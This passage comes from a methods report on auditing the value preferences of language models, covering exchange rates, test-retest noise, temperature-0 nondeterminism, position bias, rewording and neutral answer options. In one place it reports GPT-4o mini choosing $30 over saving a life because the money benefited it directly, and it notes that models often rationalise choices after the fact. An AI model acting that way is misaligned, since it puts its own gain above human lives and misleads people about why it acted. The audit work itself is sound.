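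On another view, which Ajayi and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and coauthors, a value belongs to a role the model is playing. A language model learns from text by a vast number of people, so it can write in the voice of almost any of them, and the conversation determines which voice it uses. The helpful assistant is one such character. This view explains why the same weights can give steady answers under one set of instructions and opposite answers when the instructions change. The role need not be superficial, since Ajayi and colleagues cite a series of studies linking personas to stable patterns inside the network. If this view is right, an audit without instructions describes the default assistant, not the character a company uses when it tells the model to act as a strict border official.

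The sceptical view is that asking the question creates the answer. A model's ordinary work rarely requires a settled opinion on how many ICE agents equal one immigrant. A forced choice makes the model produce an answer anyway, and small cues in the wording may decide which. Those cues are the same on every run, so the model can give the same answer every time without that answer reflecting any prior opinion. The label and preposition effects that Lin collected are what one would expect if this were true.

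An auditor can test these views by varying the wording and the role separately. A lean that persists through both changes is probably a property of the model. If it persists through rewording but changes with the role, the role view explains it better. If it changes with trivial rewording, it is probably an artifact of the question. The answer may differ between comparisons. For example, a model could have a firm preference for saving a thousand people over one, but make up its ranking of religions when asked.

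### Three hard cases

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, an older small model, often answers 57 when asked for a random number between 1 and 100. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models prompts like this one, which call for one-word answers, and found the answers distinctive enough to help identify the model. *GPT-4o-mini Behavioral Fingerprint*, a page based on Bruckner's data, shows that GPT-4o mini answered 57 in 18 of 30 tries in English and 24 of 30 in Chinese. A fair draw would produce 57 about once in a hundred tries, so the lean towards 57 is not noise, even though the answers are meant to be random.

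The tendency to answer 57 also survives translation, which makes it look more like a disposition than an artifact, although Bruckner left a systematic test of paraphrases for later work. However, the disposition is only to answer 57 when asked for a random number up to 100. When asked for its favourite number, GPT-4o mini gave 7 in 29 of 30 tries in both languages. It would be wrong to report that the model values 57, but using it to draw a raffle winner would be unfair to most of the ticket holders.

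The coin flips in the same data are more worrying for preference audits. The model said "heads" 21 times out of 30 in English and all 30 times in Chinese. Chance could conceivably explain the English result, but not the Chinese one. A model may therefore favour one option consistently without having any reason to. A forced choice between two groups could produce a similar lean even if the model had no preference between them, so auditors should include pairs that ought to come out even and check whether they do.

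Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" very differently, and this gap is harder to classify because the verdict depends on what the auditor claims. If the gap closed when the questions were rerun, it would be noise. If it stayed, and the claim was that Haiku values these people's lives highly, the label would be an irrelevant feature, and the high value would be an artifact of choosing the kinder label. If the claim was that Haiku favours things described in sympathetic language, the gap could show a real disposition, because the label's effect would be what the auditor was studying. If that claim were true, Haiku should also prefer the kinder of two names for other groups, including groups that the political right tends to defend.

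This disposition towards wording could matter in practice. A model that sorts letters to a government office might treat two identical cases differently because one writer used the harsher phrase. Training that changes how much the model values immigrants would not fix that.

An artifact such as position bias can also do harm in a deployed model. Suppose a recruitment program sends a model pairs of equally good applications, and the model picks the one listed first 60% of the time. If the program sorts applicants by surname, Adams beats Young in 60% of their comparisons. Over a million comparisons, the earlier name wins 100,000 more times than it should. Where surnames differ between ethnic groups, the program could disadvantage one group even though the model has no ethnic preference.

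An audit that averaged over both orders would correctly report that the model is indifferent between the groups, but it would hide the order effect. That effect is an artifact if the finding is about groups but a disposition if the finding is about position, and the recruitment program depends on both. Auditors should therefore publish the results for each order along with the average. The remedy also differs from the one for a biased preference, because the developer can ask about each pair in both orders and send disagreements to a person, without retraining the model.

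### Does incoherence make odd preferences noise?

It is tempting to dismiss strange results from small models with a general argument:

1. A model with real preferences makes coherent choices.
2. Small models do not make coherent choices.
3. So small models have no real preferences.
4. A choice that does not express a real preference is noise.
5. So the odd preferences of small models are noise.

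The first premise is partly a matter of definition, and it is too strong if it requires a model to be coherent about everything. A model could contradict itself about economic policy and still pick women over men in every wording and every task. An auditor needs separate evidence to answer the narrower question of whether the choices behind one particular ratio are coherent.

The second premise is an empirical claim about a mixed group of models. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted scale predicted GPT-5.4 mini's held-out choices as accurately as it predicted those of larger models, but Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, with reasoning switched off, kept all seven steps in order in only 25% of comparisons. The premise therefore needs evidence from the specific model being audited, based on a stated measure of coherence.

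The fourth premise is false because it leaves out artifacts. An incoherent set of choices can come from a rule the model follows every time, such as picking the first option whenever two outcomes are close. Even Nano's choices were far from random, since a statistical test found a significant trend across the seven steps in 86% of comparisons. An auditor can show that an odd preference is noise only by rerunning the same questions and finding that it goes away.

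Ajayi and colleagues argue that incoherence cannot be simple noise, because noise would be spread evenly across categories and incoherence was worst in some, such as religion and personal freedom. This inference is not safe, because noise causes more incoherence where outcomes are close in utility, and some categories may contain more such outcomes. The study's final set also had only one series of outcomes on religion and three on personal freedom.

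The general argument does support the weaker conclusion that an odd ratio from a model that does badly on coherence tests is more likely to be an error than the same ratio from a more coherent model. When a less coherent model gives an odd ratio, the auditor should rerun and reword the question more times before publishing the result.

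## Repeating the same question: test-retest reliability

The simplest check on an odd result is to ask the model exactly the same questions again. Test-retest reliability is how closely the two sets of answers agree, and the noise floor is the share of answers that change between identical runs. People who retake a questionnaire may remember their first answers or be in a different mood, but a model that starts a new conversation for each question has neither problem. Its answers change because of random sampling, differences in the computation, or a change in the model itself.

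### Agreement between two runs

Suppose a model picks X over Y with probability p each time. Two runs agree if both pick X, which has probability p², or if both pick Y, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The noise floor is what remains, 2p(1 − p).

| Chance of picking X | Two runs agree | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 42% |
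| 0.80 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% |

If a model picks one option 70% of the time, which produced an exchange rate of 4.4 to 1 in the earlier example, two runs of the same question will agree only 58% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. But the average of many answers can be reliable even when single answers are not. With 1,000 independent answers, the measured share would nearly always fall within three percentage points of 70%.

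Raw agreement is also hard to interpret when answers are lopsided. If a model picks the woman over the man in 90 of 100 questions in each run, two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two runs agree on 91 of the questions, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, so agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. But a model that picked the woman with probability 0.9 on every question would have a kappa of about zero, even though its bias would show up in every rerun. Kappa measures whether the model distinguishes between questions in a repeatable way, so an auditor interested in an overall lean should report the lean as well.

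For scores such as utilities, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between outcomes:

ICC = variance between outcomes / (variance between outcomes + error variance)

Suppose each fitted utility has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across hundreds of varied outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.09, or 0.92. Across ten religious groups whose utilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.04 / 0.13, or 0.31. With the same test and the same error, we can reliably rank catastrophes against minor gains but not the religious groups against each other.

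An ordinary correlation between runs can be high despite a large change. If every log exchange rate doubled in the second run, the correlation would be perfect, even though a rate of 4 to 1 would have become 16 to 1. The absolute-agreement version of the ICC would fall.

The number of repeats needed depends on the model. Lin suggests running the whole test between 5 and 100 times, or until the confidence interval is as narrow as the auditor needs. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama models up to 20 times which airports a traveller would choose to fly to from Indianapolis. The 70-billion-parameter model stopped naming new airports after 3 repeats and the 405-billion-parameter model after 4, but the 8-billion-parameter model stopped only after 17. The most popular choices settled quickly in all nine models studied, so the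 extra repeats matter mainly for options a model seldom picks.

Software can also make a model look more repeatable than it is. Lin warns that some research programs store a reply and return it whenever the same prompt is repeated. The answers then match perfectly because the model answered only once. Turning off this storage is better than adding a unique code to each prompt, since the codes would make the prompts slightly different.

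### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Reruns often differ even at temperature 0, as *JEV versus LLMs* found for GPT-6 Luna. One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because the result rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

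Rounding is only part of the explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor (GPU) repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical results every time. But a commercial service processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can lead the software to add numbers in a different order. A customer's prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

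Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have another source of variation. According to *DiFR* (2025), the experts that process a token can depend on which other requests are in the batch.

These differences are tiny, and they change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. If the model replies with a single letter, they affect only the pairs for which both letters are almost equally likely. Comparisons between similar groups are likely to include many such pairs.

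The effect is larger when a model reasons before answering, because one changed word can change the rest of the reasoning. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises what Yuan and colleagues found across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Software that keeps the order of addition fixed can remove the batch effect, but it makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. Auditors who run open models themselves can install this software, while customers of a hosted model have to accept whatever the host uses.

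Even if answers at temperature 0 were perfectly repeatable, they could make a negligible lean look like an absolute preference. A model that picks X 51% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it every time at temperature 0. If the product samples its answers at a higher temperature, the audit should too.

### Noise floors in clinical audits

The best measurements of noise in small models come from medicine. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that assesses an invented patient in stages, from triage to prescribing and follow-up. They ran it ten times on each of 16 cases, changing nothing between runs, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs give 45 pairs per case, so comparing each pair on all six decisions gives 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases.

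With Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 374 of those comparisons, or 8.7%. The decision to send a patient to intensive care was the most stable, differing in 2.2% of comparisons, while the decision to advise caution about controlled drugs differed in 17.9%. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so some of the instability may reflect a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the noise came from a minority of hard cases.

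Kappa, which corrects for how common each decision was, shows the same pattern. It is about 0.95 for prescribing an opioid and 0.58 for caution about controlled drugs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the test on five other models, and reran the four local ones at temperature 0.

| Model | Parameters | Noise floor, default settings | Noise floor, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 2.5% | 0% |
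| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not public | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not public | 8.7% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 23.7% | 2.7% |

The two models with the fewest parameters are at opposite ends of the table, so a small model is not necessarily noisy. Default settings differ between models and may explain part of the spread. A hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, changed its decision in about 10% of comparisons at temperature 1 and still did so in 2.3% at temperature 0. The number of cases also matters. An early trial with only four patients put Haiku's noise floor at 13.6%.

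Taking the majority of five answers reduced Haiku's noise floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting works well when the model clearly favors one answer, but more votes won't settle a case on which it is evenly split. Voting also changes what the audit tests, since a product that asks the model once doesn't use the majority answer.

Many fairness audits report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the tester changes only the patient's race, sex or other group. Some of those decisions would have changed anyway. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision,

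expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model admits men 50% of the time and otherwise identical women 30% of the time. The noise floors are 50% and 42%, which average 46%. Adding the squared difference in admission rates, 0.2² or 4%, gives a flip rate of 50%. A serious bias of 20 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate by only four points, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is weak evidence that a model is fair.

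The direction of the flips is much more informative. In this example, only the man is admitted in 35% of pairs and only the woman in 15%, so 70% of the flips favour the man. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce. With enough cases, it needs only one answer for each version of a case.

Young and Matthews (2026) built on this work in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Their larger study collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. Each medical case appeared with eight identities, combining four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the identity or only suggested it through a name. The models rated the patient's pain and decided on treatment.

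Changing the identity altered an answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, with a median excess of half a percentage point. By the formula above, an excess of that size in a yes-or-no decision could still mean a difference of about seven points in the rate of yes answers, because 0.07² is about 0.005. The direct comparisons are therefore more useful. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and it took a margin of about 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often the models offered one.

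None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Six differences remained significant after a correction within one model, and in all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more opioids. Differences between models were far larger, with the share of responses recommending the high dose for the White male patient ranging from 6% to 93%.

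### Retesting eight mostly small models

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) reports a much larger forced-choice test, with 366,120 responses from eight models. Most are small in the commercial sense, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3 Flash Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast. The questions set ten values, such as security, tradition and pleasure, against one another in seven professional fields. Other questions did the same for kinds of evidence and sources of information. All the models ran at temperature 0.

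Each model received a prompt containing the two competing values and the circumstances, and had to invent a suitable dilemma before choosing. Every set of circumstances had five versions, each with a newly invented story. Lee also repeated some of the questions, reportedly after three to four weeks.

When Lee repeated the same prompt, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. But they chose the same value in all five versions of a question only 57.4% to 69.2% of the time. Lee concludes that changing the story caused more of the inconsistency than chance did.

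The two figures are not directly comparable, because five answers are more likely to include a mismatch than two. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p, all five of its answers match with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵. For the least repeatable model, which changed 8.3% of its answers on the retest, chance alone would still leave at least 80% of the sets of five unanimous. The actual figures are well below that, so Lee's conclusion still holds after this correction.

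The study has other weaknesses. Only 25,920 of the responses measured consistency, and they covered four of the seven fields. Lee dates the data collection from March 16 to April 10, 2026, but first used Gemma 4 on April 9 and Qwen 3.5 on April 10, so the stated interval is impossible for those two models. Lee also cites the fact that at least three of the five versions always agreed as evidence of genuine preferences, but with only two options, at least three of five answers must agree even if they are random.

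High agreement across the whole test is also weak evidence of agreement on the closest comparisons. Models were most consistent on pairs such as universalism against pleasure, where the winner was rarely in doubt, and least consistent on close pairs such as universalism against security. An audit of religions or nationalities may contain mostly close pairs.

### When the model changes under the same name

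Retests weeks or months apart can also reveal changes in the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

Only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later. It isn't a small model, but small models reach customers in the same way. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts both times, with 5,400 calls each time. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and its preference for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

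Taken together, the nine biases measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but it is less clear which ones had changed. When Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the independent units, no single change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The 2025 responses also do not record which model produced them, so identifying the model depends on the code that requested it.

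A second run five weeks after the September 2026 test makes ordinary noise a less likely explanation for the change over the year. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities was 0.38 in that run, almost the same as before, and none of the nine biases had changed detectably. That preference had moved ten times as far over the year as in the five weeks.

Other models were less stable. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, which Facchini attributes to instability in the model because it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run. If an auditor tested one group in the morning and another in the afternoon, a swing like that could look like bias. Mixing the groups in random order and recording the time of each call prevents this.

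Sometimes the maker replaces the model outright. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its cheaper models, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model's preference for elite universities had measured 0.41, and the newer model's measured 0.61. Google announced the change in its online changelog, but nothing in the model's replies indicated it.

Companies give limited warning before they retire a model. OpenAI says it gives six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave three months for GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year.

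Two retests can separate noise from change. If an immediate rerun agrees with the first run 98% of the time and a rerun a month later agrees only 90% of the time, the model or the system running it has probably changed, since noise alone is a poor explanation for the drop. An auditor with a local copy of the weights and software can avoid such changes.

### How errors grow in an exchange rate

Because of its exponential step, the exchange rate is more sensitive to noise than the choices from which it comes. If the two groups have the same slope a, an error in the utility gap multiplies the rate by

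e^(error / a)

An error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 2.7 when the slope is 0.5, and by about 148 when the slope is 0.1.

| Error in the utility gap | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.25 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 2.7 |
| 0.25 | × 1.6 | × 2.7 | × 12 |
| 0.5 | × 2.7 | × 7.4 | × 148 |

An error of 0.5 is not unusual for a single pair. If a model picks X 70% of the time and both standard deviations in the Thurstonian model are held at 1, the standard error of the utility gap is about 0.42 with 20 answers and about 0.04 with 2,000. Fitting many pairs together also reduces the errors, but the auditor has to measure how large they still are.

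Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 7,000 to 1. With a slope of 0.1, an error of 0.5 in either direction would put the true rate anywhere from 47 to about a million. With a slope of 0.5, the range would be roughly 2,600 to 19,000. Haiku would favour undocumented immigrants over ICE agents throughout both ranges, so the direction of a preference can be well established even when its size is almost unknown.

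Exchange rates therefore need confidence intervals, and a bootstrap is a practical way to get them. The auditor draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, then refits the utilities and slopes and calculates the logarithm of the exchange rate. After at least a thousand rounds, the auditor takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval and converts its endpoints back into rates.

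The log scale matters when averaging rates or calculating standard errors. If one run gives 10 to 1 and the next gives 1 to 10, the ordinary average is about 5 to 1 in favour of X, but the average on the log scale is 1 to 1. If the rate is 4.4 and its logarithm has a standard error of 0.5, the interval calculated on the log scale runs from 1.7 to 12. Calculated directly from the rate, it runs from roughly 0.1 to 8.7, which wrongly suggests that the model might favour Y by ten to one.

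The auditor also has to choose what to resample. Resampling answers to the same questions captures only the noise in those answers. Resampling whole questions, or whole names, also captures how much the result depends on which ones the auditor chose. In Facchini's study, the fall in GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities was statistically significant when the analysis treated each call as a separate observation (p = 0.029), but not when it treated each founder name as one (p = 0.585).

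### What a retest score justifies

A high retest score justifies saying that an answer is not noise for that prompt, model version and settings. It doesn't show that the answer reflects a preference, or even a sensible judgment. In Young and Matthews's smaller study, Llama 3.2 3B gave each of six patients the same pain rating every time, whatever the patient's identity. In a pilot that included the patients' own ratings, the model had copied those ratings.

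The test-retest score should measure the reliability of the result the auditor intends to publish. If that result is an exchange rate, the auditor should repeat the whole audit and compare the two log rates.

A low reliability score on individual questions is a reason to distrust single answers. This matters to a company that asks a model once about each job applicant, because two identical applicants could get different results. The model may still be biased, since one that favors an answer 70% of the time will also show low agreement between repeats. The auditor can still report the average lean if its interval is narrow enough.

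If the exchange rate itself changes greatly between runs, the auditor should not publish it as a finding about the model. Collecting more answers may narrow the interval around the rate. An interval from 0.3 to 12 is too wide to show whether the model favours either group, while an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 is good evidence that any preference is slight on that test.

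## Errors that repeat: option order, wording and forced choice

Even a perfect retest score doesn't rule out artifacts. These can come from the order of the options, the wording of the question, the lack of a neutral answer and even spelling mistakes.

### Position bias

Averaging over both option orders can hide position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its place or label. Models that answer very differently can have the same average, as the table shows for ten answers in each order.

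| How the model answers | Picks of X when X is first | Picks of X when X is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 5 | About 5 | 50% |
| Always the first option | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Always the second option | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Mild preference for X | 7 | 7 | 70% |
| Preference for X plus position bias | 9 | 5 | 70% |

Counting answers separately for each option order distinguishes an indifferent model from one that always picks the first option. A model choosing at random between two options would give the same letter 20 times in a row only about once in 500,000 tests. This check fails at temperature 0, because even a slight bias towards "A" decides the answer whenever the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

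With one answer per order, an auditor can instead sort the pairs by whether the choice depended on content or position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) did this for an experiment in which older models chose between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Picking the same description in both orders counted as a choice based on content, while picking the same place both times counted as one based on position. Across 27 runs, a median of 40% of items were decided by position, ranging from 8% to 84%. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first description 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 picked the second 89% of the time in another.

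Option order nearly produced a false finding that Llama was biased against its own writing. Llama's product descriptions won about 20 percentage points less often when Llama judged them than when other models did. But position had decided 72% of Llama's judgments of its own text, compared with 26% of the other judges' decisions. Among the items that content decided, Llama's descriptions did about two points better with Llama as the judge.

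Many newer models favor one position less strongly overall. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first of two persuaders 45% to 58% of the time, while Gemma 27B and two versions of DeepSeek V3 picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a modest preference for early list positions in two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, and little preference in most others.

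Option order can affect a model's answers even if it picks the first and second options equally often, because the effect can run in opposite directions on different questions. When *JEV versus LLMs* repeated identical requests to Typesafe's JEV, the winner changed 1.4% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in almost 9% of pairs in each of two studies. In one study, JEV favoured the second option by 3.6 percentage points, but in the other the changes almost cancelled out.

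A model may also favour an option because of its letter rather than its position. To tell which, an auditor can label the first option "B" and the second "A" in half the prompts. In those prompts, a model that always replies "A" will pick the second option, and a model that always picks the first option will reply "B". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the letter matters more than the position, and that a preference for "A" persisted across 43 models when researchers randomised the order. Telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step.

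### How position bias distorts an exchange rate

Averaging over both orders removes the direct advantage of coming first, but it pushes every frequency towards 50%. If position decides a share d of the questions, and the model would otherwise pick X with probability p, the average is

(1 − d) × p + d × 0.5

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, with a true slope of 0.5, standard deviations of 1 and d set to 40%, the median Żatuchin found.

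| | No position bias | Position decides 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Picks 10 people over 1 from the same group | 79% | 68% |
| Picks 100 people over 1 from the same group | 95% | 77% |
| Picks 1 from X over 1 from Y | 70% | 62% |
| Fitted slope | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Fitted utility gap between X and Y | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Exchange rate | 4.4 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |

The slope falls by more than half because the compression distorts lopsided frequencies the most. The gap between the groups falls by less, so the exchange rate rises and the model looks more biased than it is.

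The opposite happens if the model relies on position only when two options are close. The slope then stays at 0.5, the gap still falls to 0.43, and the rate drops to 2.4 to 1. So an auditor can't tell whether position bias makes a published ratio too low or too high without checking which questions the bias affects.

A better approach is to estimate the effect of position along with the preferences. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting models that grade other models' answers, adds an order term b to the Bradley-Terry formula. When X comes first,

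P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sX − sY + b))

When X comes second, b is subtracted instead of added. For the model that picks X 90% of the time when X is first and 50% when X is second, solving the two equations gives a strength gap of 1.1 and a b of 1.1, so position affects its choice as much as content does. Without position bias, the model would pick X 75% of the time, compared with 70% in the plain average. If a model always picks the first option, however, b has no finite value and we can't calculate the model's underlying preference. Using a single b also assumes that position has the same effect on every question, which JEV's results contradict.

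### Can "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects often occur because a model is indifferent between the options but has to choose one. In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and replied "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both. When the models had no firm preference within a pair, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". They also found that averaging over both orders made fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

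The better predictions don't show whether "always A" expresses indifference or is just a habit. Because averaging over option orders removes the effect of position, it should improve the fit in either case.

The car example is stronger evidence, since it shows that a clear preference overrides the order effect. But a fixed bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o might still slightly prefer the car to $3,000, but by too little to overcome that bias. An answer that depends on order therefore shows only that any preference is weak compared with position bias.

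### A reworded question

The most detailed criticism of the original exchange rates is that the prompt doesn't say what happens to the group that isn't chosen. If the options are 600 Christians saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims saved, a model might treat them as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

A model's preferences between news items can look like judgments about the worth of lives. For example, a model could prefer hearing that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria to hearing that an American has, without valuing American lives any less. The Nigerian's recovery is simply good news, but the American's also implies that an American caught malaria, which is rare and might point to an outbreak.

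One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini using the researchers' released code. The critic's prompt stated who would be saved and who would die under each option. In one option, 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died, and the other option was the reverse. The preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker in both models. The rates for GPT-4o were as follows:

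| Lives compared | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese to American | 6.2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Nigerian to Japanese | 1.9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Atheist to Christian | 5.9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Muslim to atheist | 1.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the ratios moved most of the way towards 1. The critic doubted whether the test could distinguish the remaining ratio of 1.4 from 1.

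A smaller example from the same exchange is less convincing because the result is partly noise. GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of choosing to receive $30 over saving a Muslim's life, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. With the options reversed, it almost always chose the life. With the consequences spelled out, it chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order. But when the paper's first author tried the original prompt, the model had an over 95% chance of choosing the life. When the critic tried it again, the model sometimes had a 60% chance of choosing the money and sometimes a 90% chance of choosing the life. The model's explanation is also weak evidence, since models often rationalise a choice after making it.

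On the wording, the first author replied that a choice between two groups of dying people already implies that only one group will be saved. The author added that the malaria problem doesn't arise because terminal illness exists everywhere, and that a prompt stating the deaths describes different states of the world, so its utilities need not match the original ones.

Mazeika and colleagues had also tested some rewordings on the same two models, for example replacing "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" The utilities stayed highly correlated. But these rewordings leave in place the ambiguity the critic raised, and as with retests, one ratio can change a lot even when the correlation is high. The NeurIPS version of their paper includes a random baseline, in which utilities fitted to coin-flip answers predicted only 50.3% of held-out choices, compared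 with 92.0% for GPT-4o. This rules out noise as the main explanation for GPT-4o's choices, but the model could still be misreading the question consistently, which would fit a utility scale just as well.

The critic's results are good evidence that the size of these exchange rates depends on the wording. They don't show that GPT-4o treats the groups equally, since the ranking remained. The test also covered only two models and one alternative prompt, without confidence intervals. The rates alone can't show why they fell. The reworded prompt puts both numbers in each option, which may make a model respond more to quantity. Even if the lean towards Japanese lives hadn't changed, a slope for quantity about 3.4 times as steep would lower the exchange rate from 6.2 to 1.7. An auditor who repeats this comparison should publish the fitted slopes as well as the ratios.

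The first author also said that letting models reason before they answer brings exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared the results without and with reasoning to quick and considered human judgments. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning also made two small models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, more coherent. An audit should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the product it describes.

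Wording can also affect other artifacts. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) studied several biases, including those towards an option's position and alphabetical order, and found that the choice of prompt could strengthen or weaken some of them. An auditor who measures position bias with one wording therefore can't rely on the result to correct answers to another.

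### Allowing a neutral answer

A forced choice has no option for indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether this could explain GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used, in both directions and three times each, at temperature 1. One version used a four-point scale with no midpoint, so GPT-4o had to lean towards one country. The other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

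On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it answered "No preference" for every pair, which gave all 11 countries the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias may come from the test, though they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates.

This shows that GPT-4o does not rank nationalities when it has an alternative. It is weaker evidence that the forced ranking is meaningless, because developers train models to give even-handed answers, and "No preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose life is worth more. A program that makes the model rank job applicants or allocate places may not offer that reply, and any weak lean could then affect the result.

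Small models vary widely in how often they choose a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when choosing between values such as truthfulness and privacy, and when choosing between actions in moral dilemmas. In the value comparisons, neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of replies, and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends". In the dilemmas, versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral almost every time, while Llama 3.1 mostly chose one of the actions.

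A neutral option can make a ranking more informative by removing weak comparisons. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions only, the rankings agreed much better with forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values.

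The way an auditor counts neutral answers can greatly change the finding. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are neutral, 7 favour X and 3 favour Y. Discarding the neutral answers gives X 70% of the vote, which is an exchange rate of 4.4 to 1 in the earlier example. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side gives X 52% and a rate of 1.15 to 1. Any published result should therefore include the share of neutral answers alongside the ratio.

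### The format of the reply

The required answer format can change a measured preference even if the question stays the same. In one test, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly chose between two tasks from a set of 12. The tasks ranged from writing a poem to designing a lethal virus, and included doing nothing and doing anything the model liked. In one format, the models replied freely and GPT-4.1 nano extracted their choice. In the other, they had to return a structured answer naming one option.

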